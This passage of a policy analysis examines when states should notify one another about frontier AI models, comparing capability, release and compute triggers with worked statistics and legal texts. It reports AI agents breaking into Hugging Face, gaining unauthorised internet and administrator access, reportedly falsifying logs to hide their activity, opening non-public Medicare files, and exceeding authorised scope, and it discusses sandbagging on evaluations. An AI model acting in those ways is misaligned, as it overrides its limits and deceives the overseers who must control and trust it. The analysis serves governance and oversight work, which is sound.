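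| Biological and chemical weapons, higher level | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process for a regulated or new biological threat without human help | CB-2: enables a well-funded team to develop and use a new weapon without recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists | Critical level: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
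| Cyberattacks | High: automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | No separate threshold | Critical level: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
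| AI research | High: equals a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher. Critical: fully automates research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Replaces all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Critical levels: substantially accelerates progress beyond historical rates; fully automates any Google team working on AI capabilities at about the same cost |

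The companies' levels are not equivalent. Google DeepMind's higher level for weapons concerns people with modest resources, which puts it closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical. The difference is greater for cyberattacks, since a state would have to notify others about a model whose only dangerous skill was breaking into computers if it adopted OpenAI's list, but not if it adopted Anthropic's.

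### Whether two states would reach the same answer

Even if two states adopt the same company's wording and test the same model, they still have to choose a baseline for measuring how much the model helps. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. For CB-2, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model that helped a team slightly more than those 2023 models would add little on Anthropic's baseline and far more on Google DeepMind's.

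Once the baseline is fixed, the states have to interpret "meaningful" help, "reasonably hardened" targets and "many" critical systems. Anthropic makes CB-2 less vague by adding examples: a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and a weapon that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19. Two observers could picture the same team from this description, but they could not watch it make the weapon with and without the model. They would have to infer how much the model helps from less dangerous tasks, and honest experts could draw different conclusions.

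An outside observer could not tell whether a company had doubled the pace of AI progress, even though several of the thresholds for AI research contain numbers and so look more exact. Anthropic explains doubling with an example in which compute and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. A year with a combined gain of 30 would be about 1.5 times the normal pace and would fall short. But published estimates of yearly efficiency gains run from 3 to 60, so the observer could not say what a normal year is.

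The numerical thresholds also differ between companies. If automation tripled the speed of progress at a company, that would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires a fivefold speedup, assuming both used the pace of 2024 as their baseline. In either case, most of the evidence would be inside the company.

The developers acknowledge much of this. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and that one actor's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". Google DeepMind expects its assessments to "often involve some level of subjective analysis". Two states using any of these texts would probably agree about a weak chatbot or a model that had already broken into several well-protected systems. They would be much less likely to agree about a model between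 the two, for which advance notice would be most useful.

A treaty also could not simply adopt the thresholds in companies' own documents by reference, because a company could then change its government's international obligations by editing its policy. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for AI research and new weapons. OpenAI said the same month that it was rewriting its framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

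### How repeatable the measurements are

Even if states agreed on the wording, they would still have to measure the capability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It gave three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. If a treaty required notification at 40 hours, roughly a working week, the two higher estimates would trigger it and the lowest would not.

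Results also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. GPT-6 Astra, the released version of the model OpenAI had warned about, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger, but a test of cyberattacks could show a similar gap. If the notification threshold were 80%, the choice of harness would then decide whether other states were told about the model. The harness that produces the higher score is usually the right one for notification, because a capable attacker would look for it too.

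Chance also affects evaluation results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lets models attack a simulated computer network. Two versions of one model, saved at different points in its development, finished the attack in 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 runs. If a treaty required notice when a model succeeds in at least half of its runs, the second version would appear to qualify and the first would not, but ten runs are too few to support either conclusion.

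If a model has a true success rate p, and the runs are independent, the probability of exactly k successes in ten runs is

C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs succeed. A 95% interval leaves out the values of p that would make the observed result very unlikely. For three successes, the lower end is the rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, which is about 7%. The upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, about 65%. The same calculation for six successes gives an interval from 26% to 88%.

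Both intervals contain 50%, so neither checkpoint is clearly above or below the line. A model that succeeds exactly half the time would finish three or fewer runs in 17% of such tests and six or more in 38%. The results also do not show that the second checkpoint is better. If both had the same true success rate and nine successes between them, chance would produce a gap at least this large 37% of the time.

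More runs would help testers tell whether each checkpoint succeeds more or less than half the time. They would need about 30 runs for the first checkpoint if it kept succeeding 30% of the time, and about 110 for the second if it stayed at 60%.

A pass level of half the runs is also doubtful. A model that succeeds in 30% of runs has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten, and an attacker may need only one. But if any success counted as a pass, the result would depend on the number of runs. A model with a 1% success rate would probably fail every run in a set of ten but succeed at least once in a hundred. The treaty would therefore have to fix the number of runs as well as the pass level.

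### Why a low result proves less than a high one

A model can deliberately fail an attack on a test network more easily than it can fake a successful one. Some models recognise when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently from how they would in ordinary use. Performing worse than they could is called sandbagging. OpenAI plans to use elicitation methods that overcome sandbagging, or else to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's true performance. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its risk assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. However common it is, a state notified of a high score has good evidence that the model is dangerous, but a low score is weaker evidence that it is safe.

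The developer also has an interest in a low result, because a high one brings expensive safeguards, possibly a delayed release and, under a treaty, a notification to rival governments about its best model. The developer chooses the tasks and decides how much effort to put into eliciting the model's capabilities, so it can stop after a few low-scoring runs and report the result without lying.

A capability trigger that relies on a developer's own tests is weaker than a compute trigger in that the developer gives up less by avoiding it. Staying below a compute threshold normally leaves the developer with a less capable model, whereas testing half-heartedly leaves it with the same model to sell.

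Companies sometimes publish unwelcome results, as OpenAI did with Astra. But OpenAI did so voluntarily, knowing that the announcement would also make the company look careful and its model powerful. Companies would get less of that benefit from notifying rivals, so one candid announcement is limited evidence of how they would behave if a treaty required them to notify.

Secrecy makes it harder to check either kind of result. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help somebody else make one. Some tests also involve state secrets, and OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Anthropic redacts its risk reports for reasons including national security restrictions, trade secrets and public safety. Other states may therefore receive a conclusion without the evidence for it. Even the conclusion is sensitive,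 because a rival can learn from it which company's weights are worth stealing.

### Outside evaluators and shared tests

Having somebody else run or check the tests is the obvious way to counter a company's interest in a low result, but the developers accept this only in part. OpenAI will involve outsiders if it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. It promised to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test Astra's cyber capabilities before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past its threshold for AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. A model that crossed only CB-2 would not require that review.

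*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors to have deep access to AI companies, including confidential records, staff interviews and information on models the companies never release. It defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and still relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

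This matters more between rival states than within one. A domestic regulator can combine a first-level audit with its legal powers, but a rival government would want something close to the fourth level before it believed that a state's silence meant it had nothing to report. Auditors can still make honest mistakes less likely, and they can disagree with a company's method without rejecting its result. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR, for example, questioned how Anthropic had prepared a risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

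States could also agree on a common suite of tests that fixes the tasks, harness, number of runs, inference compute and pass level. This would remove much of the disagreement over measurement. Each government could run the suite on its own companies' models, so no weights would have to cross a border. Two governments that followed the same instructions should at least get results for the same model that differ no more than chance allows.

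The drawback is that developers would know in advance what their models would be tested on. If the tasks leaked, a model could learn the answers and score too high, or a developer could weaken its performance on those tasks alone and leave the dangerous ability intact. The tests would also become too easy as models improved, and once every new model passed, the suite would no longer distinguish the dangerous ones. The states would have to keep replacing the tasks, keep them secret, and trust one another with tasks that might themselves reveal how to do harm.

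Evaluation results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its model or the software around it. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those change. A treaty could adopt the same rule and require a new test after a model undergoes major post-training or is given a new set of tools. The rule is harder to apply to models with published weights, because anyone can modify them and the modified versions may go untested.

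### Notice when a threshold cannot be ruled out

The remaining replies start from the assumption that tests will stay uncertain, and concern who should bear that uncertainty. One is to build in a safety margin. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. States could likewise require notice at a 20% success rate if they think danger begins at 50%. They would then have to keep that threshold fixed. When a model sets off one of Google DeepMind's alerts but still seems far from the critical level, the company may move the alert threshold. This is sensible inside a company, but in a treaty it would let a developer move the threshold just as its model reached it.

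The other reply is to lower the standard of proof. In its August announcement about Astra, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Help Net Security reported that the assessment was preliminary and that the company had taken the same approach to biology in 2025. OpenAI had already paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it confirmed the Critical classification the following month. In this case, the lower standard led to an earlier warning that turned out to be right.

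The AISI example shows how much the standard matters. The table assumes ten runs and a threshold of a 50% success rate. A "confirmed" rule requires notice only if the whole 95% interval lies above the threshold, while a "cannot rule out" rule requires notice if any part of it does.

| Successes in ten runs | 95% interval | Notice under "confirmed" | Notice under "cannot rule out" |
|---|---|---|---|
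| 1 | 0–45% | No | No |
| 2 | 3–56% | No | Yes |
| 3 | 7–65% | No | Yes |
| 6 | 26–88% | No | Yes |
| 8 | 44–97% | No | Yes |
| 9 | 55–100% | Yes | Yes |

Both AISI results would require notice under the "cannot rule out" rule but not under the "confirmed" rule. The rules also give developers opposite incentives for testing. A developer that did only five runs could never trigger the "confirmed" rule, because even if its model succeeded every time, the interval would start at 48%. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, that developer would have to give notice even if its model failed every time, because the interval would reach 52%. It would then have to test more to show that its model is harmless, which is what other states would want.

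This approach would also produce more needless notices. In this example, a model that truly succeeds in only 20% of runs would trigger a notice 62% of the time. Needless notices would become more common as models improved and old tests became too easy to rule out a capability. States would also have to avoid applying the same caution twice. Google DeepMind already defines one of its lower levels, for models that might evade oversight, as the point where it "cannot rule out" that a model could significantly undermine human control. If a treaty required notice whenever a developer could not rule out that a model had reached that level, it would cover models with very little evidence of danger.

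Without a statistical test, ruling out that a model has reached a threshold is also a matter of judgement. A company with weak evaluators might be confident without good reason, while a careful one might admit doubts and have to notify. The standard would penalise companies for being candid unless the treaty set the minimum evidence for ruling a threshold out, including how many runs testers must complete, how hard they must try to draw out the ability, and who outside the company must agree.

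## Notifying on release or deployment

A trigger tied to release avoids arguments over test evidence, because a state only has to establish that a company has made a model available or is about to. But frontier models usually reach the public in stages, and some never do, so a treaty would have to specify which stage triggers notification.

### Six events that could count

| Event | Who can observe it | Whether the company can undo it |
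|---|---|---|
| First internal deployment | The company's own staff | It can shut the model down, but not reverse any harm done outside |
| Access for selected testers | The company and the testers, who may have promised secrecy | It can withdraw access |
| Paid interface | Customers, and through them competitors, journalists and foreign governments | It can withdraw access, but customers keep the outputs and may have trained other models on them |
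| General release as a service | Everyone | As for a paid interface, with far more outputs in circulation |
| Publication of weights | Everyone | No, once others have copies |
| Major update | The company; users may notice a change | It can restore the old version of a model it hosts, but can't recall updated weights |

The case for advance notice is strongest for publishing a model's weights, because no later agreement can reverse publication. Withdrawing a model from internal use is harder than it looks, because the company has to find every copy. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that all work with the family of research models involved had stopped by 23 July 2026. Staff then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. By then, the agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

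Internal deployment also has no obvious start date. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6, which says the company gave staff several successive versions for provisional use late in training, and more people adopted them over time. A treaty could date the deployment from the first of those versions, the last, or the point when most staff had access.

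### Where current laws draw the line

The EU's AI Act ties many duties for general-purpose models to "placing on the market", which means making a model available on the EU market for the first time. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, so a free chatbot counts.

It is an open question whether internal use counts. The Act's separate term "putting into service" expressly includes a provider's own use, but it applies to AI systems, not to general-purpose models on their own. For models, Pistillo argues from the definition of making available that internal use counts, because a company that uses a model in its own business is arguably using it in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's guidelines also list a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of placing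 on the market.

However, two exemptions may keep some internal use outside the Act. One covers systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and the other covers research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or enters service. Pistillo concludes that the Act could apply once a company builds a model into a system for internal use, unless scientific research is the only purpose. Testing before that point would probably remain exempt. It is also unclear when internal use takes place "in the Union". Giving staff in a European office access might be enough, in which case a company could avoid the Act by blocking that office's access.

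California's SB 53 is clearer about what counts as deployment. Under the definition in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count. The developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Larger companies' reports must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

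For internal use, California instead requires reports on a regular schedule. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments for internal models public, but legislators removed that requirement, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Developers must also explain in their published frameworks how they review risks when deciding to deploy a model or use it "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that the law does not define "extensively".

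New York began with a broader rule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model, except for training, development, evaluation or legal compliance. An amending Senate bill, S. 8828, replaced that wording with California's definition and added periodic summaries on internal use. The codified text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), dates from 3 April 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same starting date that Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) gave on 24 October.

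New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is worth treaty drafters' attention because it can start when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A company therefore can't gain time by delaying its final conclusion, as a state can under the International Health Regulations. New York also forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but it doesn't identify the company's models.

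The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would cover less. According to Kwon and Casper, regulators could enforce it only against systems that a company releases externally. None of the American texts requires officials to pass a report to another country. California's statute lists the bodies to which officials may forward an incident report, and all are American.

### The case for release

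A public release has a date that outsiders can check. Kwon and Casper list the signals it produces, including user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. If a government failed to give notice, other states would find out as soon as somebody used the product. A missing notice is therefore easier to detect with this trigger than with any of the other candidates.

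A state also gives up little by notifying others of a release. A rival government will read about the model on launch day anyway, so a notice two weeks earlier mostly reveals the launch date. Release may be the easiest of the three triggers to accept for rivals that have so far agreed only to talk about incidents.

The number of people who could misuse a model also rises sharply at release, when access extends from employees, whom the company can identify and dismiss, to members of the public it knows little about. If other states mainly fear that amateurs will use a model for cyberattacks or weapons, a notice shortly before release would reach them just before that danger increases.

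Under a release trigger, other states also wouldn't receive notices about projects that companies abandon before release. Suppose a company trains six large models in a year, abandons two, keeps two for research and releases two. A compute trigger could produce six notices and a release trigger only two. Each release notice would also refer to a definite version of a model, because customers expect stable versions, whereas companies change their internal systems continuously.

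A developer can avoid this trigger only by giving up public sales, which has been a major sacrifice for most companies. That sacrifice shrinks as models become more valuable inside the company. Kwon and Casper argue that automating scarce expertise, above all in AI research, could give a company an advantage too valuable to forgo, and that some uses may be too strategically important to expose to outsiders. Such a company might keep its best model to itself even if no treaty existed.

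### The Hugging Face break-in

Three events in 2026 show how each definition would have worked in practice. The first was the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report identifies two models that were involved. The main one was a research model about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few OpenAI staff used it, and the company did not intend to release it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that ran in the test with reduced safeguards.

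On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the main model a "pre-release model", which suggested it would launch. An update on 28 July instead described it as a research prototype that was "never intended for public release". A release trigger eventually produces a notice for a pre-release model but never for a research prototype.

No release-based rule would therefore ever have triggered notice of the main model. A notice about GPT-5.6 Sol would have described a commercial product with its safeguards switched on. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private data, but OpenAI attributes the main break-in to the research model.

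A rule that counted evaluation as use would have done better. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the start of reinforcement learning for this and several other research models to May and June. Agents running the main model were in cyber evaluations by 5 July, and probably by 26 June, when agents first gained administrator access to an internal software server. They first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines on 11 July. Notice at the first evaluation would have come at least six days before the break-in, and probably at least 15.

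However, OpenAI could have reported only that the model existed, because the people in charge did not yet understand the danger. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff investigated an alert and advised that the evaluation could continue. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how important the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

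Most of this chronology comes from OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the independent reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, so their review left out the earlier warnings.

The incident rules would not clearly have applied either. Nobody died, and California's threshold for financial damage is more than $1 billion. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. VOA cites a report that the agents falsified logs to conceal their activity. The evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so it is arguable whether the exception applies. If the rule did apply, the 15-day deadline would have been 4 August, counted from OpenAI's discovery on 20 July,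 but the company disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on the Medicare portal. The Australian government learned of this 84 days later, on 10 September. VOA does not identify the model behind the agent or establish whether OpenAI had released that model.

Whether the model was on the market would make little difference under the American definitions. OpenAI says the breach happened during internal training and evaluation, which California and New York do not count as deployment even if the company also sells the same model. If the model had been on the market, Australia might have received a release notice, but the notice would not have indicated a risk to a Medicare portal.

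Australia needed a prompt incident alert. Even under a notification rule that covered training and evaluation, it would have learned only that an American company was testing a model.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' summary of the report, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

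If notice were due at release, other states would have heard nothing about this model from the United States. If the worry is misuse by customers, no notice was needed, since the public never received the model. But the model still exists after its release is shelved, and a model that exceeds its instructions is a danger mainly to whoever runs it and whatever its computers can reach.

Requiring notice a fixed period before release gives a different result. If the period were 30 days, notice of an October launch would have been due between 1 September and 1 October. For any launch planned for 28 October or earlier, notice would have been due by the day of the Journal's report. The United States would then have had to send a cancellation or leave other states expecting a release that never happened.

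The table applies five definitions to the three cases.

| Event that makes notice due | Main model in the Hugging Face break-in | Model in the Medicare case | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | Never | Never, unless OpenAI had released it | Never |
| Access for third parties, except for development or evaluation (California and New York) | Never | Never, unless third parties had access for other purposes | Never, unless customers had early access |
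| Own use as well, except for development or evaluation (New York's original text) | Only if the staff's research counted as use | Only if OpenAI also used it for other work | At its first ordinary work inside OpenAI, if there was any |
| Thirty days before a planned release | Never | Depends on whether OpenAI planned a release | Between 1 September and 1 October |
| First use of any kind, including training and evaluation | By 5 July at the latest | By 18 June at the latest | Before the tests that led to the shelving |

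Only the broadest definition reliably covers all three, but it would require notice while the company was still building the model, so it would hardly be a release trigger.

### Avoidance by relabelling

Developers could also keep a model outside a narrower definition by relabeling its use. California's exception for evaluation is sensible, because giving outside testers access should not trigger the duty that their tests are meant to inform. But a company could call a thousand business customers evaluation partners, ask each for a short comment and let them use the model in their daily work. Officials would then have to decide whether evaluation was the "primary purpose". A treaty could make this kind of evasion harder by limiting the exception to, say, 50 testers for 60 days.

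Updates raise a similar problem. California requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides what is substantial. In the EU, providers decide whether a change is material enough for a new assessment. Suppose a treaty required notice when an update raised a model's success rate on a test attack by 20 percentage points or more. A developer could issue three updates of 15 points each and go from 20% to 65% without giving notice. Comparing each update with the version in the last notice would prevent this, because the second update would bring the total gain to 30 points.

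A company can also delay releasing a model while using it internally. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, apparently for ordinary reasons. Under a release trigger, a company could use a far more capable model internally for two years without having to notify anyone. It could also describe this use as research, which is hard to disprove when the company's main business is AI research.

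### Counting internal use as deployment

Defining deployment to include internal use would directly address long periods of internal use. It would also cover the settings that Kwon and Casper consider most neglected. Companies often use internal versions of their models that comply with any request, and may allow them to change code, start training runs or direct other models. Brundage and colleagues similarly think audits should cover internal deployment, because harm can occur even if a model never appears in an outside product.

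The obvious ways to limit such a rule would have missed the Hugging Face case. An exemption for evaluations would probably have excluded it, and a minimum number of users would have excluded a model that only a few staff used. Requiring notice when a company gives a model internet access would also have failed, because OpenAI had not enabled internet access for these evaluations. The agents gained access by exploiting a flaw in the software server.

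The remaining option is to count evaluation as use. But developers test many saved versions of a model, and a notice for each would make the important ones hard to find. States could instead require one notice per family of models, but members of a family can behave differently. On 19 July, agents from another internal model regained administrator access to OpenAI's software server. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, but OpenAI called it a distinct model because its post-training differed. Other states would not have learned of this difference from a single notice for the family.

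The other drawback is that a developer could postpone notice by postponing its tests, a delay that other states should especially want to avoid. The deadline could instead fall at the first test or a set number of days after training begins, whichever comes first. This would remove the incentive to delay testing, but it would make the rule partly a training trigger.

Neither change would help outsiders see what happens inside a company. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to carry out oversight but can get it only through oversight. They contrast AI companies with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time. Neither California nor New York has an independent way to verify what a company reports about internal use. California protects some employees who speak up, but Kwon and Casper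 found no such protection in New York's law. Either government could pass a company's account of its internal models to another state, but could not promise that the account was complete.

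## When each trigger fires in a model's life

A developer decides how many chips to use for a frontier model months before anyone can test it, and usually tests it only weeks before releasing it to the public. Notices tied to compute, capability and release would therefore reach other states at very different times. How much warning they give also depends on whether those states worry more about internal use or public access.

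### One model, from commitment to update

The table follows a hypothetical model. Its developer commits 100,000 chips two weeks before training starts on day 0, pre-trains for 120 days and spends another 60 on post-training. Staff begin using an unfinished version on day 150, and the public gets access on day 210. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and runs at 40% utilisation.

| Moment the notice falls due | Day | Days before internal deployment | Days before release | What the developer can report |
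|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment of chips | −14 | 164 | 224 | Planned size and dates of the run |
| Start of the run | 0 | 150 | 210 | The same |
| Crossing of 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 | 147 | 207 | The same |
| Crossing of 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 | 121 | 181 | The same, with some early test scores |
| Test halfway through pre-training | 60 | 90 | 150 | First signs of what the model can do |
| End of pre-training | 120 | 30 | 90 | Exact compute so far, and tests of the model before post-training |
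| First internal use | 150 | 0 | 60 | Tests of an unfinished version |
| Test after post-training | 180 | 30 days late | 30 | Tests of the finished model |
| Thirty days before release | 180 | 30 days late | 30 | The same, with a launch date |
| Release | 210 | 60 days late | 0 | Whatever the public can see |
| Test of a later update | 300 | 150 days late | 90 days late | Tests of the updated model |

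The date of internal deployment is the most likely to move. If internal use began six months before release, a gap as long as GPT-4's, a notice 30 days before release would come about five months into that use.

### Four moments in a training run

A rule based on compute could require notice when the developer commits its chips, when the run starts, when the total crosses the threshold, or when the run ends. Legislators may find the crossing the most natural choice because it is the moment when the model meets the legal condition. The arithmetic shows why it is a poor one. The cluster in the example performs

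100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

It therefore reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. By the end of pre-training, it has performed about 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Waiting for the crossing gives 17 days less warning than notice at commitment if the threshold is 10²⁵, and 43 days less if it is 10²⁶. The developer learns almost nothing in those 17 days. Nothing special happens to the model when it crosses 10²⁶ on day 29, and the developer has known since before day 0 that it would.

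The crossing date also depends on the hardware. A company with 50,000 of the same chips would need 58 days to reach 10²⁶, so two companies training identical models would give notice a month apart. Utilisation shifts the date too, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a notice was late.

The crossing is still useful as a backstop when plans change. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer plans a run of 9 × 10²⁵, likes the result and adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. No notice was due when the developer committed to the original run. The decision to extend training would still be a better time to notify than the crossing, because it comes earlier and the developer can record its date.

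If a state gives notice when the training run starts, outsiders can check the notice against power use and cloud records, which should change that day. Notice at the end can include the exact compute total, and others could test the model. But a treaty would have to specify whether "the end" refers to pre-training, which finishes 90 days before release in the example, or post-training, which finishes only 30 days before.

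### The EU's two-week rule

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after a model meets the compute condition or it becomes known that it will. Developers normally know in advance, because companies don't assign 100,000 chips to a run without a plan.

The European Commission's guidelines cite a recital of the AI Act noting that developers allocate compute in advance and so can know before training ends whether they will pass the threshold. Developers should therefore estimate the total before starting the large pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it doesn't, they must track actual and expected compute for the rest of the model's life and notify the Commission if the forecast rises above the threshold.

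Notice may be due once a developer can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to meet the condition, even if the developer is not certain. The notice should give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the developer reached it.

If the developer in the example completed its estimate three days before training and took the full two weeks to notify the Commission, the notice would arrive on day 11 of training, when the run had already used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. A treaty meant to give notice before training should explicitly require it instead of copying the two-week period. It would also need a deadline for the government that receives the domestic report to notify other states.

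The guidelines also count further training by the same company as part of the same model. A company that has notified the Commission therefore does not have to send a new compute notice each time it improves the model, even if a later version is far more dangerous.

### The Joint Research Centre study's proposal

The Act doesn't say when a developer "knows" that it will pass the threshold. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues tried to determine this by working out what a developer knows at each stage of planning.

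Three to twelve months before training, a company has a design concept and an upper limit on its chips, but the final compute is very uncertain. One to three months before, it has an architecture and a rough parameter count. In the last two to six weeks, it runs scaling experiments, which are small training runs that help predict how the full-size model will behave. It then fixes the configuration and commits the chips. Erben and colleagues propose requiring notice at that point, when the compute estimate is reliable but the company has not yet used most of the compute.

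At this stage the developer could report the type and number of chips, expected utilisation, the shortest and longest planned durations, and an expected completion date. Other states could use the completion date to plan their own tests or questions. Erben and colleagues also want a more detailed submission after training and another when the model is final, because the first notice can't describe the risks of a model that doesn't exist yet.

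The study is inconsistent about how early this would be. Its table puts the commitment between a few days and two weeks before training. Its summary says developers typically know one to three weeks ahead, but it recommends a notice that would typically come three to four weeks ahead. The authors acknowledge that companies keep most of their planning secret and that the timings are approximate. The difference matters a great deal to a state that wants to raise objections before training starts, but much less to one preparing for release. In the example, a state preparing for release would get 224 days' warning if the commitment came two weeks before training and 238 days' if it came four weeks before.

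A company could call its chip reservation provisional until the day training begins. In the example, this would delay notice by only 14 days, so the commitment is a fairly robust trigger even though the company controls its date.

The proposal works less well if developers stop training models in separate runs. Under continuous training, a company keeps updating one model and its compute builds up gradually, so there is no single commitment. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring notice when the company adopts a training plan that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period. That would cover, for instance, a company that expects to pass 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, but states would also have to negotiate the length of the period.

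### Tests during training, after it and after an update

A capability trigger cannot fire before the model is tested, so its timing depends on the testing schedule. In its guidelines, the Commission expects developers of the most capable models to assess risks continuously and suggests more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions, but it does not set the interval.

Developers can test checkpoints, the copies of a model they save during training. In the example, a dangerous result on day 60 would give other states 90 days' notice before internal deployment. But a checkpoint that has not been through post-training may fail tasks that the finished model would complete easily, so a low score is even weaker evidence than it is for a finished model. Developers could briefly post-train each checkpoint before testing it, at extra cost.

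The interval between tests also limits how early a warning can come. If a developer tests every 30 days, an ability that appears just after a test will go unnoticed for almost a month. Weekly tests would reduce that to a week, but the most informative tests involve experts working with the model for much longer than a week.

States could learn something about a model's capability before training by asking developers for forecasts. Erben and colleagues mention a proposal for developers to predict their model's test results from early evaluations. Regulators could later compare these predictions with the actual scores. The Commission already accepts forecast benchmark results from developers who argue that their model should be exempt from the strictest duties. Forecasts are likely to be least reliable for specific dangerous skills, because compute predicts average performance better than performance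 on any single task.

Tests after post-training cover the version customers will receive, but staff may already have been using earlier versions for weeks. Tests after release can detect abilities that come from further training or new tools. If the company hosts the model, it can test an update before switching customers over, so other states could still get some warning. The company can't do this for changes other people make to published weights.

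### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful case because the company published its main safety findings as it reached them, though the training dates are much less clear. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas. At the speed assumed in the example, those chips would pass 10²⁵ FLOP within three days, so the model was almost certainly above the EU threshold.

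The start date of the run does not seem to be public. When Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* asked whether the model came from a new pre-training run, Brockman declined to discuss internal details. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the AI Act requires the company to publish, states that Astra is not a modification of an earlier model, so OpenAI must have committed chips to a new run. The summary also says that OpenAI crawled the web for training data until about May 2026 and last collected any training data on 6 August. It does not say when OpenAI notified the Commission.

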